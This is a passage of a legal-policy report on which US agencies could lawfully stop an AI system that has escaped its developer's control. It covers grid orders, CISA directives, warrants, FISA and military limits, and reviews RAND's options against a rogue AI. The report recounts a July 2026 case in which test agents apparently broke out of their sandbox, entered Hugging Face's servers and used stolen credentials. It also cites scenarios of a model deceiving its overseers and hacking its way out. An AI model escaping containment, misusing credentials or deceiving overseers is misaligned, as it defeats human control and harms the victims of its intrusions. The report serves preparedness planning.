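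The definition in the U.S. Code refers to a "malicious act using electronic communication", which leaves room for dispute in the loss-of-control case. OpenAI's agents in July were looking for the answers to a test, and no person had told them to attack anyone, so a company could argue that nobody had acted with malice. The government could reply that breaking into a power company's computers is malicious whatever the intruder's reasons, and that Congress was concerned with damage to the grid. During an attack, a judge would probably accept the government's reading.

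Section 215A also does not cover attacks on targets other than the grid. If the agents were disrupting hospitals or banks but not the grid, the secretary could not use the section to cut the agents' power. The president could not change this by declaring a national emergency, because the section has its own definition of an emergency.

The process can move quickly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018), an internal council advises the secretary, who may skip that step if the crisis demands it. A company can ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force unless the secretary pauses it. A utility that obeys is protected from penalties under the Federal Power Act and environmental law, unless it acts with gross negligence. The section does not expressly protect a utility if a data center sues it for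 breach of contract, which could make the utility hesitate to obey.

### Emergency directives to federal agencies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can issue emergency directives that require federal civilian agencies to protect their own networks. The homeland security secretary holds the legal power to issue these directives and can use it when a known or suspected threat to those networks is serious enough. Military and intelligence systems have separate arrangements.

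In December 2020, the security company FireEye discovered that hackers, whom the American government later identified as Russian, had planted malicious code in Orion, network management software made by SolarWinds. CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately. Thousands of private organizations also used Orion, but CISA could only urge them to do the same.

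A CISA directive about AI would likewise bind only federal agencies. CISA could make them disconnect a model from their systems, revoke its credentials and block its traffic. Agencies would also have to secure systems that contractors run on their behalf. But the developer could keep the model running for everyone else. A directive in July could have protected federal data stored with Hugging Face, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to stop its test.

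### A model in one known data center

Suppose a research model is no longer under its developer's control but is still running in only one data center, in Virginia. The building's owner could pull the network cables and switch off the machines without an emergency order. But the owner might refuse, perhaps because hospitals rent servers in the same building or because the developer insists it can regain control by morning.

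Federal officials would have a strong emergency power only if the model endangered the grid. If it were breaking into water plants, they could warn the plants, have agencies disconnect from the model and try to persuade its owner to stop it. They could not lawfully invent an electricity shortage to justify cutting the power.

The president might have more room to act at first if it were unclear who was responsible. If intelligence agencies suspected a foreign military, the president could proclaim a threat of war and try to close the lines into the building under section 706, at least until investigators traced the attack to an American developer. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise run by the research organization RAND, participants playing senior national security officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that the international response depended on identifying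 the source correctly.

Even a lawful order might miss part of an AI system. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the most capable systems run across many machines, so they can't be shut off at a single point.

### Copies in several countries

Once copies of the model are running abroad, American emergency orders cannot reach most of them. Section 706 covers wire facilities "within the jurisdiction of the United States", and section 215A covers infrastructure within the country. Officials might close the American ends of undersea cables if there were a threat of war, but closing them would leave the foreign copies running and connected to one another.

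*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study by Michael Vermeer (2025), examines what the United States could do alone and quickly in a much worse version of this case, where the AI has spread or will soon spread around the world and threatens the survival of the government and large numbers of people. The study assesses technical feasibility, not legal authority.

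The most destructive option he considered was to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Each blast would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 blasts to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The computers might still survive, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold. The power grid, which people would need to fight back, is more vulnerable. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

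Vermeer found several ways to disrupt the internet, none of them reliable:

- **Routing.** The largest network operators could withdraw the announcements that tell data where to go. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but most of these operators are probably based outside the United States.
- **Domain names.** Twelve organizations run the root servers that help computers turn website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have American headquarters. If all the root servers went down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored records expired. A capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
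- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest internet exchange points and key groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned cables, besides satellites and private networks.

A shutdown would also disrupt payments, public safety and industrial controls, and make it harder for people to coordinate their response. At best it would contain the AI, and someone would still have to remove every copy.

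Vermeer's third option is to release other AI programs. Some, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread through computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Others would hunt for copies of it and delete them. He considers these tools more promising than the other options, but they do not yet exist in the form he describes. A hunting program independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might also escape human control.

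Vermeer's analysis is preliminary, and his estimates of nuclear explosions come from his reading of a chart in an earlier study. He also assumes that the AI is extremely capable. Losing domain names might seriously hinder a weaker system, but shutting down the internet to stop one would be hard to justify. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers, which he says would probably be better when officials know where the targets are. To use these measures against copies in several countries, the US government would need each country's government to act under its own laws, which is why he recommends planning with other countries before a crisis.

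*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adds that officials should not restore power or connections until they have dealt with the AI itself, since hidden copies could start up again. This could take much longer than the 15 days a grid security order lasts. The paper also recommends preparing automatic circuit breakers for accidental failures, like the trading halts on stock exchanges. Companies can install these on their own systems without waiting for Congress. OpenAI told Axios that it was aiming for fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe problems. Such procedures would work only on the company's own machines.

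## Which federal agency would lead the response?

No single agency would lead. Under the federal plan for major cyber incidents, the FBI would investigate, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency (CISA) would help the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would supply intelligence. The plan coordinates powers these agencies already have, and none of those powers clearly lets them make an AI developer shut down a model.

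### How Directive 41 works

President Obama set up this division of labor in Presidential Policy Directive 41, *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016). The directive covers any event on a computer network that endangers computers, data or the machinery that computers control. The attacker need not be foreign or even human, so the directive would apply to an escaped AI agent. The dangerous model case fits less well, because putting a model on sale does not involve a break-in. Officials might still argue that a flaw in the model's safeguards is a "vulnerability", which the directive's definition also mentions.

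The directive assigns lead agencies only for a "significant" incident, one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or health and safety. On the facts known in July 2026, the Hugging Face intrusion was borderline. The entry into Australian government websites, which became public in September, would have strengthened the argument that the incident was significant, since harm to foreign relations is enough.

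The FBI collects evidence at the victim's site, works out who is responsible and links related incidents. It got this role because there is often a chance that a foreign government is involved in a significant incident. CISA gives victims technical help and looks for others with the same weakness. The intelligence director's office analyzes the threat and identifies what the government does not know. A private victim deals with its own customers and lawyers, and with reporters.

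These agencies meet in a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which can include companies and state officials. Senior National Security Council committees can order the group to be formed, and so can the Cyber Response Group, a standing White House body of senior officials from across the government. Any two agencies that regularly attend the Cyber Response Group can request one. Under the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), if the incident causes physical damage, the coordination group joins with the officials managing that disaster. Each agency keeps control of its own staff and legal powers throughout.

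Under the directive, federal responders generally let the affected company decide when to tell the public and other companies. This is reasonable for an ordinary victim but could cause trouble in the loss-of-control case. In July, OpenAI was both the source of the attack and one of its targets, so responders who treated it as a victim would have left it to decide when to warn everyone else.

### Is the plan still current?

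Neither the directive nor the more detailed National Cyber Incident Response Plan appears to have a replacement. CISA's draft update of the plan, *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025), kept the structure of Directive 41. In August 2025 CISA's website still described the update as a draft, with the public comment period closed. According to SecurityWeek, the draft separates a detection phase, in which officials decide whether an incident is significant, from a response phase. CISA also promised further documents on issues that the plan alone could not cover, and an escaped AI system would be a good subject for one.

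The offices named in the directive have changed more than its text has. In 2016 the president's cybersecurity coordinator chaired the Cyber Response Group. The White House abolished that job in 2018, and in 2021 Congress created a national cyber director, who advises the president and coordinates policy across the government. The annex lets an "equivalent successor" chair the group, but it does not specify whether that means the national cyber director or someone on the National Security Council staff.

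The cyber director's office has been unstable. Sean Cairncross left in November 2026 after clashing with other officials over AI security, as Geller reported in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (2026). Trump first put Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, in charge temporarily, then decided to nominate her for the permanent job. A nominee cannot serve as acting director, so Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, took the acting role on November 23, according to Geller's *US intelligence chief gets additional role as acting national cyber director* (2026).

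Clayton also leads the president's AI task force, so he now holds three of the jobs that would matter most in an AI emergency. Combining them might save time, because the official who coordinates policy would already have the intelligence. But his intelligence office works mainly on foreign threats, and its head may be slow to accept that an attack began with an American company's test. He would also have to run the intelligence agencies while managing the crisis.

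### Declaring a significant incident

The Homeland Security secretary can also declare a "significant incident" under the Cyber Response and Recovery Act, which Congress passed as part of the 2021 infrastructure law. The act's definition closely follows the one in Directive 41. Before making a declaration, the secretary must consult the national cyber director and find that an incident has happened or is likely to happen imminently, and that the resources otherwise available are probably not enough. A declaration lasts up to 120 days and can be renewed. The power expires in November 2028.

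A declaration opens a special fund, for which Congress provided $100 million over five years. CISA can use the money to hunt for intruders, analyze malicious code, protect networks and help replace damaged equipment. It can help private companies as well as governments, so a company like Hugging Face could qualify. But the money would run out quickly if the response needed a lot of computing power. At the rates in the earlier Ohio data center example, $100 million would pay to rent 10,000 AI chips for less than five months.

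The secretary also becomes responsible for coordinating the technical help agencies give victims. The declaration does not let the secretary enter a developer's offices, demand its records or switch off its computers.

### Disaster aid under the Stafford Act

The Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, could help with the physical consequences of an AI emergency. It allows the president to make two types of declaration. One is for a "major disaster", which means a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. A flood would qualify if an AI system caused it by opening the gates of a dam, but an AI system's shutdown of hospital computers would not.

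An "emergency" is much easier to declare. The president only has to decide that states need federal help to save lives, to protect property, public health and safety, or to avert a catastrophe. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could then send generators, water and medical staff to a city whose hospitals had lost their systems. Federal spending on one emergency is normally capped at $5 million, but the president can exceed that limit if lives or property remain at immediate risk.

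The president usually needs a governor's request before declaring an emergency under the Stafford Act. No request is needed when the federal government has primary responsibility, as when Bill Clinton declared an emergency after the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. An AI attack on federal computers might also justify a declaration without a request. An attack on a private hospital chain would be harder to describe as primarily a federal responsibility, although Donald Trump used the same provision for the whole country in response to COVID-19 in 2020.

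Most of this aid goes to state and local governments, individuals and certain nonprofits, so an ordinary company would get little of it. The president can direct federal agencies to support the relief effort but gets no authority over the company whose AI caused the damage.

### Which agencies have AI duties?

The June 2 executive order on AI security divided the government's AI work among several departments. Latham & Watkins lists the main assignments. CISA had to issue directives to speed up the defense of civilian agencies' networks, and it had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. The Treasury had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) would jointly design the classified test used to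 decide which models the voluntary review covers. The attorney general would prioritize prosecuting people who hack with AI.

| Agency | Main duty in an AI emergency | What it could order an AI developer to do |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department and FBI | Investigate the attack and prosecute those responsible | Comply with warrants and other court orders it obtains |
| CISA | Help victims and protect civilian agencies' networks | Nothing; its emergency directives bind only federal agencies |
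| Commerce Department | Test models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, if developers agree | Get export licenses, or give defense orders priority |
| Treasury Department | Run the clearinghouse and lead for the financial sector | Stop dealing with foreign parties under sanctions |
| NSA | Protect military and intelligence systems and help test models | Nothing; it can ask for cooperation |
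| Energy Department | Lead for the energy sector and protect the grid | Follow certain orders about electricity, if the grid or its supply is in danger |
| White House | Coordinate the agencies and advise the president | Only what a statute lets the president order |

These assignments poorly match the agencies' legal powers. The order gives the Commerce Department only a consultative role in designing the classified test, as the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out. Yet ten days after the order, Commerce used export controls to force Anthropic's models offline. Treasury has a leading role, but the center doubts that an agency with expertise in banking security can manage AI risks for the whole government.

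The Energy Department may get a larger role. A bill from Senator Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have it evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are, according to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organization Apollo Research. Such evaluations would help officials prepare but would not stop a model that has already escaped.

On October 4 Trump added Clayton's task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to answer questions about how the government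 should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

The task force has told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Companies may well comply after seeing what happened to Anthropic in June. But a White House task force cannot create a legal duty to report, so a company would not break the law merely by ignoring the instruction.

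### Does CISA have enough people?

Victims would call CISA for technical help, but the agency has lost much of its staff. The Brennan Center reported in June that the administration had cut the workforce by a third and forced out nearly all senior career officials. CISA had about 3,400 employees when Trump returned to office, so the cut removed more than 1,000 people. The White House had proposed cutting CISA's budget by another $700 million. The agency had gone without a Senate-confirmed director since the start of Trump's term, and the administration was still looking for permanent leadership in late November, according to *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

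CISA has been trying to organize its remaining staff. In November it gave them guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). This should help in a single large incident, but it is less likely to help if AI agents attack hundreds of organizations at once, because each victim may need its own specialists. The significant incident fund could pay for contractors, but they would be scarce then too.

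### What have preparedness studies found?

Researchers had warned about several of the problems that appeared in July. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) adapted scenario analysis, which planners use for threats they cannot predict exactly. They wrote a plausible scenario for each of three threats: a loss of control, the theft of a model's weights by a foreign power, and the use of a published model to make biological weapons. They then asked how the federal government would detect and respond to each one.

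In the loss-of-control scenario, a company uses a new model to speed up its own AI research tenfold. Tests suggest the model will soon be able to deceive its overseers and hack its way out. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but executives refuse because they fear a less careful competitor. Some employees want to warn the government but do not know whom to call.

The paper divides preparedness into detection, escalation and response, and finds gaps in all three. Officials might learn about the danger late. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not see why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security. Its proposals include a hotline staffed by AI specialists, inspectors inside the companies, regular drills, and a clearer division of duties among agencies.

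The July incident partly confirms this. The federal government learned of it late, but the first failure to escalate was inside OpenAI, where staff let the test continue after a security warning. A government hotline would not have helped much, because the people who saw the signs did not think they had an emergency. Inspectors might have helped if they had known what to look for. The researchers invented the scenarios and did not test them on officials, so the scenarios can reveal a missing procedure but cannot measure how well agencies would perform.

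Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt the dangerous model's development, secure its weights, and convene AI and national security experts in the first 48 hours. Officials could convene the experts at any time, but no statute clearly lets them force a developer to stop work or take custody of the weights.

RAND published a framework for loss-of-control emergencies in 2025, written by Elika Somani and colleagues. It emphasizes organizational readiness and coordination among the many parties involved, according to Gruetzemacher's review of the field. RAND's broad definition of loss of control, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, covers "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. July's escape arguably fits, because the agents could have done far more damage than they did.

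The 2026 incident management paper from Gruetzemacher uses a much narrower definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The July incident would probably not count, because OpenAI regained control of its agents within weeks. The paper bases its classification on earlier research, not on a simulation or an exercise. It separates adversarial cases, in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it, from accidental ones, such as many systems interacting faster than anyone can supervise. It recommends automatic circuit breakers only for accidental cases and step-by-step escalation by officials for adversarial ones.

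The paper's measures for accidental cases at the middle of its three severity levels include emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators and emergency controls on computing power. American regulators have no clear power to impose either on a domestic developer. The framework also omits detection and verification, even though the companies needed several days in July to establish whose agents were responsible.

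Stix and colleagues offer a way to fit the definitions together. They reviewed the literature and placed 12 scenarios on a graph of severity and persistence, using economic damage as a rough measure of both. The mildest group, called "deviation", falls below the economic threshold that Homeland Security uses for national-level events. The July incident probably belongs in this group. A plan written only for catastrophes would not have been used while OpenAI's agents were moving through Hugging Face's servers, when stopping them was still fairly easy.

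### The first 72 hours of a loss of control

Suppose an American developer's research model escapes from a test on a Friday evening and begins breaking into a hospital chain's computers. No foreign party is involved, but nobody outside the developer knows that yet.

**Hours 0 to 12.** The hospital chain notices the intrusion and calls the FBI, which must quickly notify the other agencies under Directive 41. The developer has no general federal duty to call anyone, though some states require reports to their own offices. A 2022 federal law on critical infrastructure gives companies up to 72 hours to report a serious incident to CISA, under rules that CISA writes. But that duty falls on the company that suffers the attack, and a victim that used all the time allowed would report just as this three-day period ended. *Nobody has clear authority to make the developer speak up on the first night.*

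**Hours 12 to 24.** The FBI and CISA ask for a coordination group, and the Department of Health and Human Services joins as the lead agency for healthcare. CISA sends a team to the hospitals at their request. By Saturday afternoon the FBI has traced the attack to the developer, which says it has the model under control. The Commerce Department's AI center may have the best experts to check that, but it depends on the developer's consent. The FBI can seek a warrant for evidence of a crime, and Commerce could try the Defense Production Act's power to demand information, which requires officials to define the inquiry first. *No agency has the job of deciding whether the developer is right, or a quick way to make it run a test.*

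**Hours 24 to 48.** The Homeland Security secretary consults Clayton, declares a significant incident and releases money for more investigators. The FBI now wants the model off. The developer wants to keep one copy running, because its engineers hope to learn from it where the others went. This is a real technical disagreement, and the developer could be right. The coordination group can discuss it but cannot settle it, since the group has no powers beyond those of its members. Clayton can take the dispute to the president, who faces the same lack of a statute. *Nobody in the federal government has clear authority to order the shutdown, unless the model starts to endanger the grid.*

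**In hours 48 to 72**, ambulances are driving past hospitals that cannot admit patients. The governor asks for help, the president declares a Stafford Act emergency, and FEMA sends medical teams. The developer, under pressure from the White House and its customers, finally shuts the model down on Monday afternoon. CISA's team keeps looking for hidden copies of the model on the hospitals' machines, but it can check other companies' computers only if those companies cooperate.

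Under the White House's annex, when an incident affects several federal agencies, the agency that owns a system decides when it is safe to restart it, after written advice from the budget office and the lead agencies. The annex has no similar procedure for private developers, so a company can restart its model without asking anyone. OpenAI needed nobody's permission when it resumed its hacking tests in July, the day before the agents escaped.

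## What may the FBI, the intelligence agencies and the military do inside the country?

With a judge's approval, the FBI can search computers across the United States, delete malicious code from them and seize machines that criminals have used. The intelligence agencies usually need a foreign target. The military can defend its own networks but generally cannot enforce the law against civilians. Congress wrote nearly all of these rules with human enemies in mind, so they are poorly suited to a case where people lose control of an AI system.

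### Warrants and remote searches

The Fourth Amendment generally requires federal agents to get a warrant before they search or seize property. To get one, they must show a judge probable cause, meaning a fair probability that something connected with a crime is in a particular place. That something can be a tool used in the crime, even if it belongs to someone who did nothing wrong, so a warrant could let agents remove a server from a cloud company's building. This would stop any model running only on that server.

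A magistrate judge can ordinarily approve searches only in one federal district. This hampered investigations of botnets, networks of infected computers that hackers control remotely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024), the Justice Department argued that a large case could require 94 simultaneous warrants, one for each district. Since 2016, Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 41 has let a single judge authorize remote searches beyond the district if someone has used technology to hide a computer's location, or if a Computer Fraud and Abuse Act investigation involves damaged computers in at least five districts.

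The 2016 rule would suit an AI system that had spread copies of itself around the country. It would have added little at Hugging Face in July, because a victim can invite investigators onto its own machines. Agents may also act without a warrant in some emergencies, such as when a life is in immediate danger. If a server were about to disable a hospital's ventilators, agents could probably unplug it first and go to a judge afterward. But judges developed the emergency exception mostly for homes and physical evidence, and it would justify only as much interference as the danger required.

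### A precedent: the PlugX removal

PlugX is malicious software that lets hackers run commands on other people's Windows computers and steal their files. Mustang Panda, a hacking group paid by the Chinese government, used a version that spread through USB drives and received commands from a server at one fixed internet address. At least 45,000 American internet addresses contacted that server between September 2023 and December 2024. By then French police had gained access to the server.

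This version of PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command, found that it did not affect the owner's files, and asked a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania for permission to use it. Under the plan described in the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, whenever an infected computer contacted the server, agents would ask for its internet address to check that it was in the United States, then send the command. They could not copy the owner's files or change anything else.

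Each warrant lasted 14 days, so the FBI had to keep going back to court. It obtained nine, the first in August 2024, and the last expired on January 3, 2025. The Justice Department announced that the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. The owners found out later, because the FBI had asked to delay notice until January 11 in case publicity led the hackers to change the software. It then planned to reach owners through their internet providers and to post announcements on government websites.

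The FBI had several advantages that it might lack against an AI system. The software was familiar, all the infected machines reported to one server, and the hackers had supplied the means of removing it. Testing a removal method would be much harder against an AI agent that writes new code as it runs.

Investigators can also disrupt networks that have no central server. The computers in the Kelihos botnet passed instructions to one another, so the FBI obtained warrants to send them false routing information until they connected only to a server it controlled. The security company CrowdStrike and federal agencies used a similar method against the Sality botnet, according to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* (September 2026). This method could isolate copies of an AI system that depended on one another, but a copy that could work alone would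 keep running.

Cleaning the victims' machines may also leave the source of an attack running. In July the models directing the attack ran on OpenAI's computers, so if the FBI had only removed their code from Hugging Face's servers, the models could have broken in again.

### Could a judge order the developer to stop?

A warrant lets agents search, seize or delete something. To make a developer shut down a model and look for copies, the government would want an injunction, a court order that requires someone to act or stop acting. Under 18 U.S.C. 1345, the attorney general can ask a federal judge to stop certain crimes before any trial, and the judge can take steps to prevent "a continuing and substantial injury". In 2014 the Justice Department used this statute and one on illegal interception against the Gameover Zeus botnet. A court ordered companies that manage internet domains to block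 the hackers' addresses and redirect the traffic.

Section 1345, the U.S. Code's *Injunctions against fraud*, covers fraud, banking crimes and federal health care offenses, but not hacking as such. The health care offenses mostly concern fraud and theft, so an attack on a hospital's computers would not ordinarily count. In 2015 the Justice Department warned that judges might have no power to issue injunctions against botnets that involved neither fraud nor wiretapping. The Obama administration proposed adding hacking that affected at least 100 computers, and a bill in the 2021–22 Congress contained a similar change, but neither became law.

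In the July incident, prosecutors could call the agents' use of stolen credentials a deception, but fraud requires an intent to defraud, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have had that intent.

A hacked company may have a better route to an injunction than the attorney general. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims with large enough losses sue, and Microsoft won an order against the Trickbot botnet in 2020 partly on that basis. The act's definition of a "person" includes government entities, so a federal agency could also try to sue if a model had damaged the agency's computers. These suits require a violation of the act.

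Any order against an AI system would have to be stricter than some earlier orders against malicious software. When the Justice Department obtained a restraining order against the Coreflood botnet in 2011, it said that owners of infected computers could opt out if they wanted to keep the malicious program. If even one owner opted out of an AI cleanup, the system could spread again from the remaining copy.

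### Whose crime is it?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes a person's state of mind part of the crime. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) applies this to three situations. If a user tells an agent to break into a company, the user has committed an ordinary crime with a new tool. If the user gives a vague goal to an agent known to be good at hacking, the case depends on how predictable the break-in was, and a user who deliberately avoided finding out may count as having known. If nobody wanted or expected the break-in, intent is very hard to prove.

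The law firm adds that ignored warnings or disabled safeguards could change that last conclusion. The July incident involved both, which makes it more like the case of the vague instruction. But neither shows that anyone knew the agents were inside Hugging Face.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, propose a way around the problem. One offense in the act applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that running a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and a path to the internet could be reckless. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him.

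But the access must still be intentional, even if the damage was only reckless. Robert Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI built a sandbox to keep its agents away from them. A prosecutor would have to persuade a judge that launching a hacking agent behind a weak barrier amounts to intending the access, and no court has ruled on that question.

The problem would be smallest on the first night, because agents can get a warrant with only probable cause that a crime has occurred and do not have to name a suspect. When a hospital finds an unknown intruder in its network, a judge will reasonably assume that a person sent it. If the FBI then traces the attack to a failed test, the legal basis for further warrants weakens even though the danger is the same.

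The FBI could partly fix this by telling the developer exactly whose computers its model had entered. A developer that kept the model running after that could hardly claim not to know. Notice also mattered in a recent civil case. A judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped through customers' Amazon accounts, largely because Perplexity continued the access after Amazon told it to stop. Alston & Bird notes that the injunction is on hold during an appeal.

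President Trump's June order made prosecuting people who hack with AI a priority. This makes the threat of prosecution more credible, but the order cannot remove the requirement of intent.

### Why the intelligence agencies need a foreign target

The CIA has the strictest limits at home. The statute defining its director's job allows "no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions". This restriction dates from 1947, when members of Congress worried about creating a secret police. The agency could find out whether a foreign government was behind an attack, but it could not demand an American developer's logs or direct the effort to contain a model. Abroad, it can carry out covert action if the president approves it in a written finding.

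Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, sets further limits for all the intelligence agencies. They may collect, keep and share information about Americans only under procedures that the attorney general has approved, and inside the country they must use the least intrusive technique feasible. An American AI company generally counts as a "United States person" under the order. The order also lets intelligence agencies lend equipment and experts to other federal agencies, so NSA specialists could help the FBI examine a model under the FBI's legal authority. A president can change the order without Congress, but not the statutes that also protect Americans.

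The most important of these laws is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA. To monitor someone inside the country under its main procedure, officials must convince a special court that the target is probably a foreign power or the agent of one. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve surveillance immediately, but must notify the court and must apply for an order within seven days. The facts must still meet the foreign-power test. If the court refuses, officials must stop and generally cannot use what they learned, unless it reveals a threat of death or serious injury.

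An escaped model that works for nobody is neither a foreign power nor an agent of one. The president can also approve some surveillance for up to a year without a court order, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that this power covers only channels used exclusively by foreign powers and property they openly control. There must also be no substantial likelihood of picking up Americans' communications. A rented server in a commercial data center would not qualify.

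FISA's limits matter less if the companies cooperate, because a victim can let investigators watch an intruder on its systems and a developer can hand over its own records. The limits would cause the most trouble if a developer refused and officials did not yet have enough evidence of a crime to get a warrant.

### The status of section 702

Section 702 of FISA let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. It expired on June 12, 2026, but the collection continues because existing orders remain valid until their own expiration dates. The surveillance court had approved a new set of yearlong certifications on March 17, according to the Brennan Center, so companies must keep complying until March 2027.

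Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want Congress to renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) before its new members arrive in January. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and other privacy advocates oppose renewal without major reforms. They have long sought a rule requiring agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

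In an AI emergency, section 702 is useful mainly against foreign attackers, who often use email and cloud accounts with American companies. The same article gives the government's estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. If the law stays expired after March, officials will generally need a FISA order for each target, which could be slow if a hacking group used hundreds of accounts. Section 702 never allowed the government to target Americans or anyone inside the country, so renewing it would not help with an American model that had escaped its developer.

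### What the military may do

Cyber Command runs the military's operations on computer networks. Congress has authorized the defense secretary to conduct these operations, with proper approval, to defend the country, including in response to malicious activity by a foreign power. In 2018 Congress also authorized the president to have Cyber Command take proportional action in "foreign cyberspace" if Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an ongoing campaign of attacks. Cyber Command could then disable a hacking group's servers overseas. At home, its clearest task is to protect the military's own networks.

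The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to "execute the laws" unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Pentagon rules that Congress required also bar troops from taking a direct part in searches, seizures and arrests. Troops can still share information, lend equipment and give technical advice. Cyber Command could tell the FBI how to disable a server, but an FBI agent with a warrant would have to do it. These limits generally do not apply to National Guard troops under a governor's command.

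Congress has written exceptions for emergencies involving nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which might apply if someone used AI to make one. It has written no comparable exception for AI itself.

The broadest exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops inside the country in any of these situations:

- A state asks for help against an insurrection.
- Rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts.
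- Violence or a conspiracy obstructs federal law, or deprives people of constitutional rights that their state cannot or will not protect.

Courts have deferred heavily to presidents on such judgments since 1827, but a runaway model does not fit the act well. The president must first order the insurgents to disperse and go home, which makes sense only for people. It would also be hard to argue that the courts could not deal with a server if a judge could sign a warrant. The act might apply if the model's damage led to riots, or if armed supporters kept federal agents out of a data center. Troops could then restore order, but they would still have to respect the Constitution.

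### Is disabling a server in Virginia law enforcement or defense?

Suppose AI agents on a rented server in Virginia are attacking hospitals and the Pentagon's payroll system, and the president wants Cyber Command to disable the server remotely.

The argument for calling this defense is that the military would be stopping an attack, without arresting anyone or collecting evidence for a trial. The Prize Cases allow a president to meet an armed attack with force at once, and courts have accepted operations with a mainly military purpose even when they also helped the police. If the military could not act, an enemy could gain protection from it by renting a server inside the United States. In October 2001, Justice Department lawyers went further and concluded that the Posse Comitatus Act did not restrict military operations against terrorists at home, though in 2008 the department advised against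 relying on that opinion.

On the other side, the server belongs to an American company and may serve innocent customers, Virginia's courts are open, and disabling someone's machine looks very much like a seizure. The government's practice supports this view. In April 2026 the FBI reset routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked in more than 23 states. The Justice Department obtained a court's approval first, even though an operation against a foreign military has at least as strong a claim to count as defense as any other domestic network operation.

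The Pentagon also went to court when attackers targeted its own internet addresses. In a March 2026 operation against four botnets, its criminal investigators executed warrants to seize American domains and virtual servers, SecurityBrief US reported. Those investigators work for the Defense Department's inspector general. Congress has exempted the inspector general's investigations from the Posse Comitatus Act, but Cyber Command has no such exemption.

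Officials may have had time to get a warrant and preferred the safer course, so these examples do not prove that the law required one. But getting a warrant in an emergency need not take long. The FBI agent in the PlugX case swore to the affidavit by telephone.

The law enforcement view is therefore stronger in most cases. The defense argument could succeed if a foreign military controlled the server, the attack resembled war and people would die before a judge could act. It would be much weaker if the AI agents turned out to have escaped from an American company's test, because there would be no enemy. Cyber Command could still block the agents' traffic at the edge of the military's own networks.

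The table applies these rules to the three test cases. It has no row for the FBI acting on the president's order, because the president cannot waive the warrant requirement.

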